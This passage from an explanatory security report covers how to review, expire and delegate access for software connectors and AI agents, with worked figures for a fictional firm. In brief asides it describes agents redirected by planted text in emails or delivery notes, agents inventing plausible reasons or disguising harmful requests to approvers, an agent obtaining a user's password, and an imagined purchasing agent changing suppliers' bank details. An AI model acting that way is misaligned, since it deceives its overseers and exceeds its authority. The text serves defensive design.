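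A better review interface improves speed more than accuracy. Jaferian and colleagues compared their own interface with two commercial products in a study with 340 people. Their interface made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

A reviewer who doesn't understand a permission usually keeps it, partly for fear of causing an outage. Baumer and colleagues point out that the reviewer takes the blame alone for a wrong removal, which comes to light quickly, while a wrong approval stays hidden and everyone who approved the same access before shares the responsibility.

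Students who saw no preselected answer kept 57.8% of the permissions when the right share was 50%. They faced no consequences, so fear doesn't fully explain why they kept too many. The researchers suggest that people prefer to leave existing arrangements alone. When the software preselected "remove", students removed about ten more permissions each but were no more accurate overall.

Reviewers who face hundreds of lines every quarter could easily develop the habit of approving requests by reflex, which NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on AI agents, calls "consent fatigue". Forcing them to explain each decision may not help much. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a reviewer who typed question marks into every box when the company required a note with every approval.

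### The hours a review takes

Suppose a larger company has 10,000 authorisations for software and reviews them all every quarter, spending two minutes on each:

10,000 × 4 × 2 minutes = 80,000 minutes ≈ 1,330 hours a year

This is about three quarters of one employee's working year. Two minutes is enough to read an entry and check when the program last used its access, but not to make the enquiries that Neil and the finance manager made. If one authorisation in twenty needs half an hour, the total rises to about 2,270 hours. Baumer and colleagues note that an organisation might not finish one review before the next starts.

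One of their suggestions for reducing the work is to review only permissions that are new, changed or not yet reviewed. This suits employees better than software. If someone had approved the connector once, it would never be reviewed again, because its permissions would stay the same even after the finance department stopped reading the reports. Grouping related permissions is safer. For example, Neil could deal with everything left over from the courier's trial in one decision.

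### How long unneeded access survives

Let T be the number of days between reviews, and q the chance that a review removes a particular authorisation that nobody needs any more. The need can end at any time between two reviews, so the next review is T/2 days away on average. Before one review succeeds, (1 − q)/q reviews fail on average, and each failure adds another T days. The average survival time is therefore

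T/2 + T(1 − q)/q days.

For example, quarterly reviews (T = 90) with q = 0.5 give 45 + 90 = 135 days. The table gives the results for other intervals, along with the yearly workload of reviewing 10,000 authorisations at two minutes each.

| Days between reviews | Hours a year | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 330 | 223 days | 548 days | 3,468 days |
| 180 | 670 | 110 days | 270 days | 1,710 days |
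| 90 | 1,330 | 55 days | 135 days | 855 days |
| 30 | 4,000 | 18 days | 45 days | 285 days |

Reviewing twice as often halves the average time an unneeded authorisation survives, but doubles the work. Doubling q, the share of unneeded authorisations each review catches, cuts the survival time by more than half, as the formula shows when rewritten as T × (1/q − 1/2). Frequent reviews therefore achieve little if they are careless. A quarterly review that catches one unneeded authorisation in ten leaves each in place for well over two years on average, compared with about seven months for a yearly review that catches nine in ten.

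The yearly review in that comparison could take the same 1,330 hours as the four quarterly ones if reviewers spent eight minutes on each authorisation once a year instead of two minutes four times. It is uncertain whether the extra six minutes would raise q from 0.1 to 0.9, since the students who took longer were no more accurate. Reviewers would have to spend the extra time finding out what a program is for, which the students already knew from their page.

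Once reviews are accurate, holding them more often helps more than improving their accuracy further. Starting from q = 0.9, perfect accuracy would shorten the survival time under quarterly reviews from 55 days to 45, while switching to monthly reviews with q unchanged would shorten it to 18.

The students' results correspond to a q of about 0.75, which means unneeded access would last about 75 days with quarterly reviews. The telecommunications company probably did much worse. If 22.8% of its access really was excessive and every removal was correct, its reviewers caught about 27% of the excess according to Kern's figure, and about 5% according to the figure that Baumer and colleagues cite. With quarterly reviews, unneeded access would last about 290 days in the first case and four and a half years in the second.

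Like the calculation for Klue, the formula is too optimistic because it ignores authorisations missing from the list. Suppose a company's list omits a tenth of its authorisations, and its quarterly reviews catch 90% of the unneeded ones on the list. The first review then catches 81% of all unneeded authorisations, and the formula gives a survival time of 66 days. But about one in ten unneeded authorisations would survive four reviews, because reviewers would never see the omitted ones. If each review caught 81% of whatever was left, only about one in 800 would survive. Such a company would gain more from completing its list than from a fifth review.

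A company can also review powerful access more carefully than the rest. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 authorisations can reach sensitive data or change other permissions. Spending ten minutes on each of these every quarter takes about 670 hours a year, and spending two minutes a year on each of the others takes 300. The total of about 970 hours is well below the original 1,330, even though each review of a powerful authorisation is five times as long. PCI DSS allows this for software because it lets companies set the review interval according to risk.

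### Removing access that nobody uses

Software can withdraw access that has been idle for a set time, without needing a reviewer to decide. The NIST catalogue includes a control that disables accounts after a period of inactivity that the organisation chooses.

A 90-day inactivity limit ends abandoned access 90 days after its last use. To remove it as quickly on average, a quarterly review would have to catch two thirds of unneeded authorisations, and it would take far more staff time. The limit also works when nobody knows who owns the account, and it would very probably have disabled Klue's abandoned credential long before the attack.

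A short inactivity limit cuts off jobs that run rarely, such as Calder's annual-accounts program. A 400-day limit would protect that program, but it would also leave every abandoned key active for 400 days. It is better to keep the short limit and list the exceptions, each with an owner and a next review date, because access on the list could otherwise be forgotten too. Under NIST's text, some infrequently used accounts, such as those for special tasks, should remain available.

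The rule also depends on good records. Kern describes access logs as significantly limited in availability and analytical power. Some systems don't record when a program last used a key, and a system that deletes its logs after 90 days can't show that a program ran six months ago. A thief's activity can also look like normal use. When the attacker in the Gainsight case tested old tokens, a system that recorded only the date of last use might have listed the working ones as active.

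A more basic problem is that a program can use access every day without needing it. Comparing the connector's individual permissions with the logs would have been more effective than an idle limit, because the logs would have shown that the connector never deleted a customer or changed another user's access. Neil could have removed those permissions without asking anyone what the program was for.

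But suppose the connector copied each customer's phone number along with the day's sales, although the finance department's reports never included phone numbers. The logs would show the connector reading them every night, so a rule that removes unused permissions would leave this one in place. A reviewer would need to know what was in the reports to see that the permission was unnecessary.

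## Granting access only for the task

Under just-in-time access, a program gets a permission when a task starts and loses it automatically when the task ends, whereas an access review removes a permission some time after the program has stopped needing it. Zero standing privilege is the more ambitious aim of leaving no privileged permission in force between tasks. Calder could set up just-in-time access for its connector and still be far from zero standing privilege, because Neil's administrator account would keep all its permissions between tasks.

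### The nightly connector, reworked

Suppose the supplier lets Calder run the connector on a server that Calder rents. The connector already has its own Salesforce user, which can read only sales records. Neil also sets up an issuing service, a separate program that gives other programs short-lived tokens. A night's copying then goes like this:

1. **Proof of identity.** At two o'clock the connector asks for proof of what it is. Calder uses SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs. Software on the server checks properties of the process that is asking, such as its program file and the system account it runs under. If these match an entry that Neil registered earlier, the software issues a signed document that names the connector and soon expires. As South notes, a program that gets its identity this way doesn't need a stored password or key.
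2. **Request.** The connector sends this document to the issuing service and asks to read sales records.
3. **Policy check.** The service compares the request with Neil's rules. The connector may read sales records once a night, between 2:00 and 2:30, and only while Calder's scheduling software lists the copying job as open.
4. **Token.** The service obtains an access token from Salesforce that lasts 15 minutes, and passes it to the connector. There is no refresh token.
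5. **Expiry.** The connector finishes copying at about ten past two, and the token stops working at a quarter past. Nobody has to remember to withdraw anything.

Access for fifteen minutes a night comes to about 91 hours a year, compared with 8,760 under the original grant. The connector would be in use for 67% of the time it had access, up from 0.7%.

The tight limit can make the copying fail. If the job takes 25 minutes after a busy sale, the token expires partway through and the once-a-night rule blocks a second one. Neil then has to choose between issuing tokens that last longer, loosening the rule and accepting an occasional failure.

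SPIFFE works here because Calder controls the server. South points out that the method depends on knowing and controlling the machines a program runs on, so it doesn't extend easily to another company. If the connector stayed on the supplier's servers, Calder would have to rely on the supplier to identify the program requesting access. This limitation is serious because the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts all used connections that belonged to suppliers.

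### What a thief could still do

The table compares standing access with the nightly grant. In both columns, the connector uses the limited Salesforce user, so only the timing of access differs.

| What the thief has | Standing access | Nightly grant |
|---|---|---|
| A copied access token | Reads sales records until the token expires | Reads sales records until 2:15 at the latest |
| A copied refresh token and the connector's secret | Reads sales records at any hour until someone revokes the access | Doesn't arise, because there is no refresh token |
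| Control of the connector's server | Reads sales records at any hour | Reads sales records for 15 minutes each night |
| Control of the issuing service | Doesn't arise, because there is no such service | Gets whatever access the service can issue to any program |

Granting access only for the task helps most against copied credentials, because a token found in a log file or an old backup will almost always have expired. Calder could also tie each token to the connector's own key, as Okta recommends. One method for this, mentioned in NIST's August 2026 blog post on agents, is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession.

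As with hourly rotation, the improvement is much smaller if the thief controls the connector's server, because the thief can then use the nightly token alongside the connector or request it before the connector does. At the speed of the Klue theft, 15 minutes would be more than enough to copy everything the Salesforce user can read.

The once-a-night rule helps Calder notice the thief. If the thief requests the token before the connector does, the service refuses the connector and the morning reports fail. If the thief requests it later, the service refuses the thief and records the attempt. A careful thief would avoid both outcomes by copying the connector's own token from the server's memory.

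### Acting for a user, with less at each step

Unlike the connector, which acts for the company, an agent often acts for one person. When Hannah's agent starts a sub-agent to look up the deliveries for sixty late orders, an OAuth extension called token exchange (RFC 8693) lets the two use separate tokens, so the agent doesn't have to pass on its own.

The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens. One represents Hannah, the user it is acting for, and the other proves the agent's own identity. The agent also specifies which system and permissions it needs. If the server's rules allow the request, the server returns a new token that names Hannah as the user and the agent as the "actor". The sub-agent can then exchange that token for one of its own.

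| Holder | What its token allows | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah's agent | Reading the late orders and emailing the customers who placed them | 60 minutes |
| Sub-agent | Reading the order numbers and postcodes of those orders | 10 minutes |

If a misleading delivery note redirects the sub-agent, it can't email anyone, and it loses its read access within ten minutes. The log also records that the sub-agent made the request, that the agent had started the sub-agent, and that both were working for Hannah.

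The token exchange standard lets a program ask for fewer permissions, but the server's rules determine whether each token must be narrower than the one before. Under the standard, the record of earlier actors is only for information, so a system that receives the sub-agent's token must base its decision on Hannah and the sub-agent, without considering the agent between them.

Ordinary OAuth scopes may also be too coarse. A scope can cover all orders, but it usually can't be limited to sixty particular orders. NIST describes two additions meant to help. Rich Authorization Requests let a program specify the details of the access it requests, and Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry information about the original request through a chain of programs.

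### Asking a user who has gone home

If the courier's agent asks for customers' phone numbers after Hannah has left for the day, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets her own agent ask for her approval without a browser or a consent screen. Her agent sends the authorisation server a request with a short message, such as "Share the phone numbers on 12 late orders with the courier?" The server forwards the request to Hannah's phone, where she can approve or refuse it when she is free.

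South describes three ways for the agent to get her answer. It can check with the server at intervals, wait for the server to notify it that an answer is ready, or have the server send it the full result. Checking at intervals suits batch work, and having the result sent is fastest.

The agent writes the message, so if somebody has redirected the agent, it could describe a harmful request in harmless words. Hannah's phone should therefore also show the permissions the new token would grant, which the server can supply without relying on the agent.

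CIBA doesn't reduce the number of approval requests, so Hannah could still end up approving them unread. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one possible remedy, where the agent lists the actions it expects to take and the user approves the list once. Hannah could read such a plan in two minutes. But the agent has to know in advance what it will need, and the approval covers everything in the plan for as long as the plan runs, so she saves time by granting broader access.

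NIST also warns that an agent could ask its user for a password through a Model Context Protocol feature that lets agents request more information during a task. The agent could then log in as the user, without the limits that token exchange imposes. The protocol's documentation warns against using the feature to request sensitive information.

### The right to ask

Neil's rule lets the connector request a token every night and has no end date, so it is a standing permission, like permanent eligibility for a Microsoft role. It needs an owner, an end date and a periodic review, as the original permission did.

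The review should at least be easier. For programs that use the issuing service, Neil's rules form a complete list of which of them may request what access, and the service records every request. Neil could see at once that a program hadn't requested access since March, but he still couldn't see whether anyone needed the reports.

The same problem comes up when a company retires an agent. Revoking its current token achieves little if the agent can request another a minute later. South recommends deleting the agent's identity and telling every system that has a record of it to do the same. SCIM, a standard many companies use to create and remove employees' accounts automatically, could carry that instruction. A draft extension to SCIM would give agents their own type of record, with attributes such as an owner.

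### Approval without a person

Nobody at Calder will be awake at two in the morning to approve the connector's request, so it has to be approved automatically, using rules. An automatic approval is only as reliable as the facts it is based on. The rules can safely check whether the copying job is open, because that information comes from the scheduling software and the connector can't change it. A reason supplied by the requesting program is much less reliable. If a customer's email has redirected Calder's order agent, the agent can easily make up a plausible reason for requesting another customer's order history.

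PORTICO relies on trusted events, which avoids this problem and suits coding, where a test passes or fails. It is harder to find a trusted event that shows an agent's reason for reading a particular customer's file. Otsuka and colleagues list checking an agent's intentions among five problems that no current technology solves.

In its comments to NIST, the identity software company Spruce Systems (2026) proposed that an agent needing more than its current permissions allow should send a request to a human approver or another authorised agent. According to the company's blog, SpruceID, the request must make sense out of context, so that somebody can judge it later without having followed the task. This is sensible for human approvers, who may see the request hours afterwards. Using a second agent as approver would remove the wait, but the same misleading text could deceive both agents if both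 read it.

A company can sort access requests by how much harm they could do. Calder might automatically approve requests to read order dates, send any request for customers' phone numbers to Hannah, and require both Neil and a colleague to approve changes to a supplier's bank details.

### A service that can open everything

The issuing service at Calder can obtain tokens for every program that uses it, so it is a better target than any single program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 programs have standing access and each has a 1% chance per year of having its credentials stolen. On average, thieves get the access of 0.4 programs a year. Now suppose all 40 programs use the issuing service, which prevents every separate theft, but a thief who breaks into the service gets the access of all 40. If the chance of a break-in is *p* per year, the average loss is 40 × *p* programs a year,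 which is less than 0.4 only if *p* is below 1%.

The two averages are equal when *p* is 1%, so Calder gains only if the service is harder to break into than a typical program. At 0.1%, the average loss falls by nine tenths, to 0.04. But when a loss happens, it covers all 40 programs, and a company might reasonably fear one such loss more than 40 small thefts. The estimate also overstates the service's benefit, because a thief who controls a program's server can still request tokens in the program's name.

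Calder can limit the damage by running separate issuing services for its most sensitive systems, and by denying each issuing service any permission that no program uses. Many issuing services sign their tokens, and other systems accept a token because its signature is genuine. The signing keys need particular care because somebody who steals one can make new tokens elsewhere, and the service's own log won't record them.

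On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens, which were still a draft when NIST recommended them in its August blog post. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that NIST produced the guidelines with the US cybersecurity agency CISA to show government agencies and cloud providers how to issue, check and revoke tokens securely.

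### Systems that accept only a fixed key

Some systems can't accept short-lived tokens. Suppose Calder's warehouse runs a stock program from 2009 that accepts only one password and can't handle expiry dates. South describes a workaround in which a gateway, a program that all requests must pass through, checks a short-lived token and then uses the old password to contact the stock program.

The connector never receives the password, so a thief on the connector's server can't copy it. Neil can also limit which programs use the gateway and at what hours, and the gateway logs which program made each request. But the password still works all day, so anyone with an old copy can bypass the gateway unless Calder also blocks direct connections to the stock program.

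A gateway is worthwhile because it moves the standing access to a place Calder can guard better, but Calder shouldn't record the stock program as having no standing access.

### Outages

A program with a fixed key can work whenever the system it uses is running. A program with short-lived tokens also needs the service that issues them to be running. If that service is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year.

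An outage would rarely affect the nightly connector. It makes one request a night, so it would meet an outage about once in 1,000 nights, or nearly three years, and could try again a few minutes later. Outages would be a bigger problem for a program that works all day. If it uses 15-minute tokens and renews them halfway through, it can always survive an outage of seven and a half minutes. With one-hour tokens it can survive half an hour, but a thief who copies a token may have up to an hour to use it. Every program that relies on the service would fail in the same outage, perhaps including the one Neil needs to repair the service.

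Calder should therefore keep an emergency administrator account that works without the issuing service, with its password in a safe and an alarm on every use. This account is deliberate standing access and, like any other standing access, needs an owner and regular testing. The greater danger is that during a bad outage somebody gives ten programs permanent keys as a temporary fix. Most organisations in the Delinea survey already considered standing access necessary for uptime.

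Task-only access also helps least with programs that run all day, because they have no idle hours when access could be removed. A program that monitors for fraud around the clock would need at least 96 fifteen-minute tokens a day and would still have access at every moment. A copied token would soon expire, which is useful.

### Where the standards stand

Most of the technology for granting access only for a task already exists. In an August post, NIST wrote that companies can use short-lived, narrowly limited tokens today, and named OAuth and SPIFFE as starting points. It also wrote that just-in-time access is not yet in general use, and described what many companies do instead. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents long-lived keys because that is often the fastest way to get a trial running, and leave the keys readable in settings files and logs. Companies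 run agents that exist for only a few minutes, but don't always give them credentials that expire as quickly.

NIST's main project on the subject is at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published the draft that proposed applying existing identity standards to agents. In it, they mostly ask for advice. One of their questions is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions, which is the hardest part of granting access by task. The proposed project would cover agents inside companies, such as those that help staff, analyse security data or deploy software. It would initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

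The comment period ended on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned project to demonstrate how agents can prove their identity and receive permissions. NIST's series of blog posts continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

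The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, describes it on a web page titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI". It links to a summary of the comments and gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback now welcome at any time. The centre intends to produce a practice guide based on working examples that it builds in its laboratories from commercial products. Until then, companies have the individual standards but no tested NIST design for combining them for agents.

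Other standards groups are still at work. In March a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems whose use and deployment are "still maturing". Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, in the groups for OAuth and for the identity of running programs. She adds that much of the discussion wasn't particularly new, because standards groups have worked on authentication and delegation for decades.

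### Temporary access first, or a list first

Access reviews are slow, and reviewers tend to approve permissions they don't understand. Under zero standing privilege, permissions expire automatically, so removing them doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing them, and an attacker can't use them after they expire.

Many of those who argue for task-only access sell tools that provide it, including Delinea, Aembit and HashiCorp, whose Vault issues short-lived credentials. Since October, Aembit has offered to give each employee's personal agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization*, a directory last updated on 17 November, lists 16 tools for managing agents' identities and permissions, of which 14 are commercial. But NIST, which doesn't sell such products, also favours short-lived tokens.

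Others see nothing wrong with temporary access but argue that a company should first find its programs and give each one an owner. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent that a team connects through an existing service account to save time. Within two weeks it has approved purchases outside company policy and changed suppliers' bank details. The faults Bradshaw lists include long-lived credentials, the lack of a named sponsor, and the lack of any declared limit on what the agent could do alone. Shorter-lived credentials alone would have changed little, because the agent could have done all the damage during its ordinary working hours with a fresh token each time.

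VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article sponsored by the vendor Cisco, lists four things that older identity systems lack. The first is finding the agents a company already has. The others are credentials tied to hardware, permission for each individual action, and a continuous record of what agents did.

Beginning with a list also helps because an issuing service has to tell programs apart, and many agents have no identity of their own. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If five agents at Calder use one key, Neil can't move them to temporary access until he finds out which five they are.

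A company should list its existing access before making it temporary. Moving all known programs to temporary access would have left Klue's abandoned credential working, because nobody remembered it. The order matters much less for new access. Calder could decide today to give every new grant an end date and an owner, even without knowing anything about its old grants, and the number of forgotten permissions would at least stop growing.

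Good evidence on the results would compare the same company's programs before and after the change, counting stolen credentials that still worked, jobs that failed and permanent exceptions that staff added later. Palo Alto Networks surveyed companies about how much of their privileged access was temporary, but its estimate doesn't show whether those companies had fewer thefts. The PORTICO experiment made a direct comparison, but under controlled conditions, where nobody had to keep an issuing service running or make a stock program from 2009 accept a token.

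Without better figures, it makes sense to start with programs that have powerful permissions but run for few hours, because they offer the largest gain for the least work. At Calder, Neil could start with the annual-accounts program. He could grant and withdraw its access by hand each January, without an issuing service, provided he puts both dates in his calendar.
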